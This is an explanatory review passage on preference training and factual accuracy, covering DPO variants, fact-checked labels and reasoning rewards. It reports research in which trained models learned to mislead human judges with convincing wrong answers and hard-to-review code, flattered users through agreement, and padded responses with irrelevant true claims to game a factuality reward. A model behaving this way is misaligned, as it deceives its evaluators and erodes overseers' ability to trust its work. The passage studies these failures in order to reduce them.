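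In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which pushed judges towards testing the code instead of reading it. It also made fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

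In the comparison most informative for developers, reported in an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance rose far less than it had with the proxies, so reinforcement learning by itself was not the main cause of the misleading responses. However, the reward on QuALITY covered only the choice of answer, and training did not make the explanations more useful. The arguments were generally unconvincing, so judges often chose "unsure".

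The programming set-up also shows how verifiable rewards can fall short. Training rewarded programs for passing two unit tests, an automatic check that involved no human preferences. But two easy tests leave most of a program's behaviour unexamined, and the result looked much like that of training on human approval.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and both tasks were hard to judge in the time allowed. The team didn't vary the judges' skill or time limits, or try more detailed forms of feedback. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to find. The direction of the change within each model is the reliable part of the result.

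### From a wrong verdict to a wrong label

Judges in this experiment assessed responses one at a time, whereas a preference pair requires a choice. A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose a judge considers a correct and a wrong response separately and accepts the correct one with probability $a$ and the wrong one with probability $f$. If the judge accepts only one, it wins, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. The wrong response then wins with probability

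$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(a - f)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 80%. The wrong response then wins about 30% of comparisons when the false acceptance rate is 41.0%, and about 43% when it is 65.1%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct response's average lead falls from 0.82 points to 0.30, so a much smaller advantage in style is enough to cancel it. If a developer collects new labels on the trained model's responses, those labels will contain less information about correctness than the first round did.

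Real judges may do better than this, because contradictions between two responses show them what to check, or worse if the wrong response is more polished.

### Length, tone and agreement

Explanations can increase readers' confidence without giving them better grounds for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions along with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions unaided, so they had to rely on the explanation. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had selected questions to cover the range from low to high model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so some of the overestimate may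 reflect an unusually hard set of questions.

That objection doesn't apply to length. In a second experiment, the team generated explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. People trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Two explanations that support the same answer equally well are tied, but readers would still be more confident in the longer one. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, not preference, but a judge trying to pick the correct response will presumably pick the one that seems more likely to be correct.

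The same experiment suggests a remedy. The wording of the answers ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure" (UC Irvine, 2025). When it matched the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer, readers' confidence came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, responses that honestly express uncertainty may lose comparisons. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious responses got the lowest overall ratings. Those models had instructions to sound unsure about everything, not just where they had reason to be, but a developer who trains on overall ratings could easily remove useful hedging along with the useless kind.

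According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. The equal ratings could mean that users missed the errors, or that they noticed them and valued the eloquence anyway. Either way, if comparisons followed those ratings, the accurate system would have no advantage in preference training.

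Experiments that hold the information constant make it easier to isolate the effect of style. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) similarly found that a warm chatbot led people to agree with more of its incorrect answers.

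Not every pleasant manner has this effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes research on flattering advice in which a warmer, more informal tone didn't change the advice's influence, but endorsing the user's actions did. These findings don't flatly contradict one another, because the experiments varied different things (warmth, politeness and conversational style) and measured different outcomes. But a developer can't assume which way a given style will push judges, and has to test it.

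The evidence that people like agreement is more consistent. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "People are the ones who choose an agreeable AI"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart. The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies.

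Hall and Hart's experiment is about enjoyment and engagement, not accuracy, since relationship problems rarely have a known correct answer and feeling that one has learned something is weak evidence of having learned it. They also looked at only a single conversation on a single kind of topic. Still, a rating collected at the end of such a conversation would probably reward the chatbot that prompted less thought. Lee also cites earlier work at Anthropic in which people sometimes preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a correct one.

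Judges may not recognise this preference in themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which participants tended to regard agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Asking such judges to choose the more objective response could therefore strengthen their preference for agreement. In the same experiments, one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversation enjoyable.

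The default chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment had much the same effects as the validating one. The experiment can't establish whether preference training was the cause, though OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 is a reason to suspect it. A chatbot's default manner may also come from the demonstrations its developer collected or the standing instructions the developer gives it. Researchers would need the developer's labels to separate these causes, or versions of the same model from before and after preference training, as Wen and colleagues had. Experiments on judges can show what a set of labels is likely to reward, but not how much those labels shaped a particular product.

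### Helping judges to find errors

One objection is that these experiments tested poor judging. A developer could instead hire experts, give them time and sources, and supply tools that point out mistakes.

Expertise and care help, but experience and motivation alone may not be enough. When Hosking and colleagues annotated responses themselves, they found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed. Wen and colleagues trained and screened their judges, dropping ten of 45 readers and ten of 20 programmers, and paid more for correct verdicts. The remaining judges still accepted most of the wrong answers from the trained question-answering models.

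A more serious objection to that experiment is that judges had too little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 English words, which takes around fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In three minutes, judges could not read the whole source, so a well-chosen quotation could easily decide their verdict. The groups that established the correct answers were not rushed. However, the ratings behind the task-specific reward also came from people with no time limit, and false acceptance still rose by 24 points when hurried judges assessed the resulting model. Training on ratings made without a time limit still produced arguments that misled people with less time, and most users are also short of time.

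Liao and Sundar gave one group of participants an icon warning that information might be incorrect, a second a verification button they could click, and a third a button they had to click before continuing. A fourth group got none of these. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button. McVerry reports that nearly half of participants checked when they had the option. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so the required button is better evidence of the effect of checking itself.

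Yazan and colleagues found a similar divide among people searching for information with a chatbot. Some always checked its answers, others never did, and many kept relying on it even when they had fact-checking tools. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this correlation may partly reflect the kind of people who choose to check. Developers should make checking part of the labelling job. They can require paid annotators to open a source before choosing, but they can't require this of users who click a thumbs-up button.

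Language models can also help the judge by criticising a response, debating the answer, breaking the task into parts or writing test cases. The potential is easiest to see in programming, where judges typically relied on three to five tests of their own, while the benchmark had 34 per problem. The case for critiques and debate is harder to assess because, as Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024, most work on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that finds obvious mistakes may help little if training has already taught the model to avoid them.

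Wen and colleagues' own attempt at automatic detection shows why this kind of test matters. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to flag incorrect programs. Other researchers had already tried a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it scored 99.3% at detecting incorrect programs, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The probe from Wen and colleagues also worked well on that model, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model.

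## Training experiments on factual accuracy

If judges overlook false statements, a developer can run a separate fact check and build the preference pairs from its results. Several teams have compared training on these pairs with training on ordinary ones, which helps to show whether any improvement in accuracy came from the fact check.

### Correcting the labels

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) introduced F-DPO, a variant of DPO, in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They started from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked each response as factual or hallucinated (containing false or unsupported statements). A language model also rewrote some correct responses to include two or three subtle errors, which produced more pairs with a clear factual difference. The final dataset had 45,000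 pairs. In 20,000, only one response was factual; in 15,000, both were; and in 10,000, neither was.

One change F-DPO makes to DPO is label flipping. If the chosen response contains a factual error and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps their labels. For example, if annotators preferred a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the bare answer "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the chosen response. If the factuality check finds no difference between the responses, F-DPO keeps the original preference, even when both are wrong.

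The other change is a factual margin. Write $g$ for the gap $h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$ in the DPO loss. On pairs where only the chosen response is factual, F-DPO subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from this gap:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g - \lambda\,]\big)$$

The team set $\lambda$ to 100. In ordinary DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair's effect on training falls by four fifths by the time $g$ reaches 22. With the margin, the effect starts about twice as strong and hardly weakens until $g$ nears 100.

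The team trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score their responses to held-out prompts for factuality, from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
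| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in the two that started with the highest rates. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, though it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. On Qwen3-8B, flipping alone reduced the rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin alone reduced it to 15.0%. The margin alone leaves wrongly ordered pairs in the data, but it removes most of their effect. If the fact check marks the chosen response as the one with the error, the formula adds 100 to the gap instead of subtracting it, so the loss on that pair is almost zero from the start. Gemma-2-9B was an exception, since flipping alone gave a slightly lower rate (6.4%) than both changes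 together.

GPT-4o-mini supplied all the new information about facts, working without sources. It also graded the results, so a mistake it made in both roles would count as an improvement. Under its labelling instructions, it also had to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable responses as hallucinated, so the labels did not measure truth alone. Its scores correlated well with human marks on a sample (0.8). But in one of the team's examples, it gave a "factuality" score of 9 to a response that mostly refused to help bypass an agency's encryption, and a 1 to one that complied. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from more cautious responses.

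TruthfulQA has a fixed answer key, so its scoring doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and the multiple-choice score depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers. On 500 questions, Qwen2.5-14B favoured the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is good evidence that the fact check moved the model towards true answers, but it covers only one of the seven models, and recognising a true answer is easier than writing one.

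F-DPO did much less well on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, where it raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 1.7% to 3.0%. Before training, the same grader had found a much higher rate, 42.4%, on the team's own held-out prompts, and had rated 49% of the model's responses to them as inadequate in helpfulness. Part of the fivefold improvement on those prompts may therefore have come from repairing incomplete or badly formed responses.

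### What unchecked pairs reward

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns from ordinary preference pairs by examining its internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of components, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as flattery or code syntax. They kept Google's Gemma-2-2B frozen and trained a small adapter to turn these features up or down, using UltraFeedback data and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. A language model then labelled features as "alignment" if they concerned ethics, safety or honesty, and as "style" if they concerned formatting, lists or punctuation.

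The team next switched off the adapter's control over one group of features at a time and measured how much worse the adapter fitted the preferences. The loss was 2.58 with full control, 2.63 without control over the 11,143 alignment features, and 5.12 without control over the 15,391 style features. Per feature, the increase was about 37 times as large for style as for alignment, and about six times as large on the larger Gemma-2-9B. When the team trained new adapters that couldn't control the style features, TruthfulQA scores rose from 56.1 to 60.1 on the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 on the larger one.

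These results concern what helps a model match preference labels, and a feature labelled "honesty" may have little to do with whether the model can state a particular fact correctly. The adapter worked at a single layer, and the automatic sorting agreed only moderately with human sorting. The adapted models were also often incoherent, and the 2B model's win rate on an open-ended test fell from 8.5% to 1.0%. Ordinary SimPO training of all the weights had mixed effects on TruthfulQA. It raised the 2B model's score from 55.8 to 61.4, but a public 9B model trained with SimPO scored 59.4, against 61.0 for the original. So relying heavily on style doesn't always make a model less accurate.

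Summarisation allows a more direct comparison, because a program can check each summary against the source document. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tested RLHF on human judgements of the overall quality of competing summaries of Reddit posts. All three models scored lower after this training on AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source. Scores fell by 11.8 points for BART (an older, small model), 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama 3.2.

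For their own method, the team had a model write two similar summaries of each document and scored both with two automatic metrics. One measures how close the summary's sentences are in meaning to the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies what the summary states. The team kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both metrics, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. They then trained on the rest with DPO. AlignScore rose for all four models on both datasets, by 0.7 to 24.7 points.

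The labels made a large difference. An earlier method always labelled summaries produced by beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, as better than those produced by picking the most probable word at each step. It did so because beam-search summaries tend to be more consistent. When Ye and colleagues applied this rule to such pairs from BART, the model's AlignScore on news articles fell from 61.9 to 36.3. With labels from the two metrics instead, it rose to 86.1. Labels that are right on average can do serious harm if they are often wrong about individual pairs.

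Neither metric was reliable on its own. Llama 3.2's score on news articles fell from 86.1 to 84.3 in one run that used only the implication metric. Requiring the two metrics to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. AlignScore is also automatic, although it played no part in the labelling. A summary that faithfully repeats a false article would score well on it. When ChatGPT compared summaries for overall quality, it preferred those from the RLHF models, mostly because they had more detail. The new summaries won only 39% to 43% of these comparisons, so a developer who looked only at win rate would have chosen the less consistent models.

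### When the rejected answer is right

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a pair even when the chosen response is perfectly accurate. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found this problem in *Style-Debiased DPO* while teaching models the contents of new documents. They first continued next-word training on text generated from the documents, then made preference pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

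This recipe assumes the model's own answer is wrong. But on stories from QuALITY, the question-answering benchmark Wen and colleagues also used, about two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference on the facts. For example, when asked how a character reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city, both responses picked the correct option and differed only in length and layout. Ordinary DPO would make the model's correct answer less likely because of its style.

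Style-debiased DPO uses a judge model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, to find these pairs. If the rejected answer is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, the method inverts the pair, so that the model's own answer becomes the favoured one. The inverted pairs get a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. Suppose 100 pairs have one and 200 differ only in style. The weight is then one half, and the pull towards the reference answers' style is 100 − 200 × ½ = 0, which leaves only the factual signal. The cancellation holds exactly only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

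The style-only pairs are the kind of tie that Moya and colleagues would label at random. Random labels only weaken the style signal from the other pairs, while inversion cancels it but relies on the assumption about style. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not compare the two methods.

The clearest results were on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year. The table gives the share of correct answers at each stage for three models.

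| Model | Rejected answers that were right | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.6% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage where the largest share of rejected answers was correct. This is what the explanation predicts, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

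On QuALITY, the models answered multiple-choice questions about stories without access to the text. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training. Style-debiased DPO raised it to 59.2%, while ordinary DPO reached at most 56.8% across nine settings. But both of these results come from the best checkpoint in each training run, chosen by accuracy on the same questions. At the end of training, style-debiased DPO averaged 56.8% over three runs, only 0.6 percentage points above the starting level.

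The judge in this study had better information than the one in F-DPO because it could compare each answer with a reference or with the story. With only the reference answer, gpt-5-mini judged about 11% of the rejected multiple-choice answers to be wrong, compared with about 33% with the story. However, the procedure with the story also marked down answers that reused few of its phrases, so part of the difference comes from wording. On AToKE, gpt-5-mini also graded the final answers, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. On QuALITY, the benchmark's answer key determined which options were correct.

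The method also made models more verbose. Llama's answers on AToKE grew from an average of 6 words to 272, mainly because some answers repeated the same sentence until they reached the length limit. A grader that looks for the right fact and penalises only contradictions will miss this repetition.

### Retrieving facts and storing them

Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that a preference stage mainly changes how a model retrieves knowledge, not what it has stored. They write accuracy as a product:

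$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored})$$

If a model has stored 80% of the relevant facts and retrieves 70% of those when asked, it answers 56% of questions correctly. Raising retrieval to 74% brings accuracy to about 59%, even though the model has stored no new facts.

Part of the argument that the reference answers did not teach the model new facts comes from experiments. The model's own answers already agreed with the references on about two thirds of the training questions, so many of the facts must have been in the model. Ordinary DPO used the same references and brought no clear improvement, although it should have helped too if they had been teaching the model new facts.

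The rest is theoretical. The best solution to the RLHF objective, $\pi^*$, must score at least as well on that objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty for drifting:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]$$

Rearranging gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. The ideal model can't move far from the reference model unless the reward rises a lot. To conclude that its stored facts hardly change, we also have to assume that storage varies smoothly with the model's output probabilities. A real model can exceed this bound if it trains for too long.

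The change in the QuALITY answers fits the argument. Before preference training, the model usually gave just an option letter. Afterwards, it tended to recall the story at length before choosing. It became reliably right on 443 questions that both the original model and the ordinary DPO model got reliably wrong, but the reverse happened on 303 questions. When it was wrong, it typically told a coherent but false version of the story, as confidently as when it was right.

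One result on AToKE is harder to reconcile with the idea that training leaves stored facts intact. On one type of question about current facts, Qwen3-8B failed 1,001 questions after training that it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered 725 that it had previously failed. In about 72% of the new errors, it gave the fact from a different case. The answers alone don't show whether training overwrote the original facts or only made them harder to reach.

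If preference training is poor at adding knowledge, using chosen responses full of facts that the model lacks could make it less accurate. *FLAME* (2024) reports such a case. In one set of pairs, the chosen responses were biographies written with the help of retrieved documents, and the rejected ones were biographies from the model alone. The chosen biographies were more accurate, yet DPO on these pairs made the model hallucinate more, likely because it learned to imitate their confident detail without learning most of the facts. DPO did make a model more accurate when the pairs came from its own output and an automatic fact-checker, FActScore, scored them.

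### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore splits a text into separate claims and checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used FActScore to build preference pairs automatically. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them for truthfulness, and trained a model on the resulting preferences with DPO. In the version published in 2024, they report that at the 7-billion-parameter scale, the trained model's error rate was 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions.

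The check limited the training topics, because every person or medical condition had to have a Wikipedia page. Another score used no reference, only the model's confidence in its own claims. This score adds no outside information, so any improvement has to come from information already in the model, and it can't correct an error that the model makes confidently.

Most of these methods still label whole responses. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels smaller parts of each response, so training can discount the false ones. The team evaluated the trained model with FActScore as well as with the model that had labelled the training data, in case the trained model had only learned to score well with the labeller.

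Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also have trouble with facts. They owe much of their ability to verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming, which evidently don't ensure factual accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured precision, the share of a response's claims that were supported when checked, on six sets of open-ended questions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning.

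Chen and colleagues used VeriScore, which extracts claims from a response, searches Google for evidence, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The original version takes about two minutes per response. They cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made it fast enough for online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new responses and training on their scores.

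In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on its own most accurate responses, and then with either DPO or online reinforcement learning. For DPO, they sampled ten responses per prompt and paired the two with the largest difference in precision, as long as their lengths were within 10% of each other. Without such a limit, the chosen responses tend to be shorter, because leaving out false claims shortens a response. DPO then teaches the model to write much shorter answers.

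For online training, the reward of a properly formatted response was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's response}]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is essentially precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, and adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the response to the original model's. The weight $\lambda$ is unrelated to the margin $\lambda$ in F-DPO. The main version used $\lambda = 0$, which removes the second term, and $\mu = 0.1$.

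The relevance term is needed because a model can score highly by making true but irrelevant statements. A response with 10 supported claims out of 20 gets 0.48 from the first term, and adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.73. In an early experiment, a model was asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes. It responded that he was an immigration attorney and that it knew little more, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

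| Training | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Own best responses only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Then online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Then online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO improved precision almost as much as online training did, so the claim check was useful with either method. DPO had a lower win rate than the main online version (37.8% against 54.4%), but only the online version used a relevance judge, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. With precision as the only reward, online training's win rate also fell below 50%. A developer might recover some of DPO's lost quality by choosing pairs for relevance as well as precision, but the team did not try this.

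Web search gave VeriScore access to information that the model might lack, and VeriScore covers far more topics than a check against Wikipedia. But a language model still had to interpret the evidence. VeriScore also graded the final results, although it used different language models than in training. A different judge assessed overall quality. No one checked the improvement by hand, partly because doing so costs an estimated $4 for each long response.

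### Labels that are right by construction

Sometimes a developer can tell which response is honest without a judge. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied models that call external tools, such as a function that looks up the time in a given town. If the prompt doesn't include the necessary tool, any result that a response reports from that tool must be made up.

The experiments started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before using tools. When a request required a tool and the prompt provided none, the model invented one in 90.2% of cases. When the prompt provided only an irrelevant tool, the model misused it or invented another every time. Telling the model not to use tools that weren't provided lowered these rates only slightly, to 87.5% and 98.9%.

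The team then trained the model with DPO on two kinds of preference pairs. When the tool was missing, the chosen response admitted this and the rejected one made up a result. When the tool was available, the chosen response used it and the rejected one declined to help, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to refuse. The hallucination rates fell to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the model's score on ordinary tool-using tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

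Even with labels this reliable, DPO reversed only part of the increase in hallucination. Before it learned to reason about tools, the same model hallucinated in 34.8% and 54.7% of cases, though its task score was only 0.22. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which for DPO is one result on one model. A different mix of the two kinds of pair might have preserved more of the model's usefulness.

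## Training experiments on reasoning

In mathematics, a program can check a final answer almost instantly, so developers can label preference pairs without human raters. Training on such pairs has produced large gains in accuracy. It is less clear what the models learned, because each label covers both the answer and all the reasoning before it.

### Pairs sorted by the final answer

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat, an older Meta model, from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. A program sorted them by whether the final answer matched the key, and the team did not check the reasoning. Each preference pair combined a solution with the right answer (chosen) and one with a wrong answer (rejected). The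 team trained the model on these pairs and repeated the process for four rounds in total, with the newest model writing fresh solutions to the same problems each time.

To stop DPO from making the chosen solution less likely, the team added a term that rewards the model for making it more likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and $\alpha$ is the new term's weight, which the team set to 1. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

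| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions only | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| New loss, first round | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| New loss, last round | 81.6% | 20.8% | 86.7% |

Trained on the same GSM8K pairs, ordinary DPO scored 61.8% and the first round scored 73.1%, so the added term accounts for the difference. Without that term, the chosen solutions did become less likely during training. Supervised training on the chosen solutions alone also made the wrong ones more likely, so the rejected solutions mattered too. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy to 74.8%, but a second round with fresh solutions helped more, raising it to 78.0%.

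Part of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had. Before training, it scored 70.7% on GSM8K when it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Training may have helped it find answers on the first attempt that it could already find often, much as Yamamoto and Kawahara argue for stored facts. But the trained model scored above 70.7% with single attempts, so training did more than make its most common answers more reliable.

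The ARC-Challenge result is a reason not to equate this gain with sound reasoning. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some of the chosen arguments probably reached the right option by luck. Accuracy still rose by 8.9 points, even though bad arguments counted as preferred when they reached the right option.

### Pairs that differ at the first wrong step

Rejecting a whole solution also penalises the parts that were right. For response B in the earlier train example, a more precise pair would keep the correct beginning, "180 / 2.25 =", in both responses and contrast "80" with "85".

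Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built about 10,000 pairs of this kind in three stages:

1. The model solved problems in numbered steps, and the team kept the solutions whose final answers were wrong.
2. GPT-4 or a person read each solution as far as the first wrong step, which became the rejected step.
3. The model wrote several new continuations from the correct steps before the error. The team kept those that reached the right answer, and the first new step in one of them became the chosen step.

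A continuation can reach the right answer despite a bad first step, so the recipe also allows GPT-4 or a person to check the chosen steps.

The loss is still that of DPO. Write $p$ for the shared steps and $s$ for the next one. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so

$$h_\theta(p,s) = h_\theta(p) + h_\theta(s \mid p)$$

The first term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when DPO takes the difference between them. Step-DPO is therefore ordinary DPO on two responses that share a beginning and stop after the next step. The new information comes from whoever located the error.

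With 5,000 pairs for each method, ordinary DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 61.7% to 62.5%, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 54.8% before training, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. The test has 5,000 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller model's gain could easily be chance. Steps written by the model itself also worked better than GPT-4's corrections (55.8% against 55.1%), but that difference could easily be chance too.

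A later comparison by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, is less favourable to Step-DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each approach and tested it on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. One round of Step-DPO raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.8%, while one round of Pang and colleagues' method, which uses no information about steps, raised it to 58.2%. The difference is only seven problems, but locating the error brought no visible advantage.

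Other researchers have tried to extract more from each solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a process reward model to score every step, whereas Step-DPO corrects only the first wrong one. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes CausalFlow, a method that changes individual steps to find which one caused a failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction.

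### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

A developer can also build pairs without marking any answers, by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2025 for the reasoning version of its open model OLMo 3, using Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. It applied DPO to these pairs after supervised training and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute reported that further supervised training on the strong model's responses made OLMo 3 worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it and gave reinforcement learning a better starting point.

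Such labels can contain a lot of information about correctness. Suppose the strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and the weak one 30%, and their errors are independent. Only the chosen response is right in 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one is right in 6%. So when exactly one response is right, it is the chosen one about 90% of the time.

In the other 38% of pairs, both responses are right or both are wrong, and the label rewards whatever else distinguishes the strong model's responses, such as layout or rechecking. Some of these features may help with reasoning and others may be spurious. A gain in accuracy after this training can't show which ones the model learned. The reinforcement learning that follows checks answers, so it can correct some of DPO's errors.

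### Changing the loss and changing the labels

If answer-checked pairs improve accuracy, the credit could belong to DPO or to the answer check. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran experiments that help to separate the two. They compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

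$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. DPO has the same limitation, because it needs one right and one wrong answer to form a pair.

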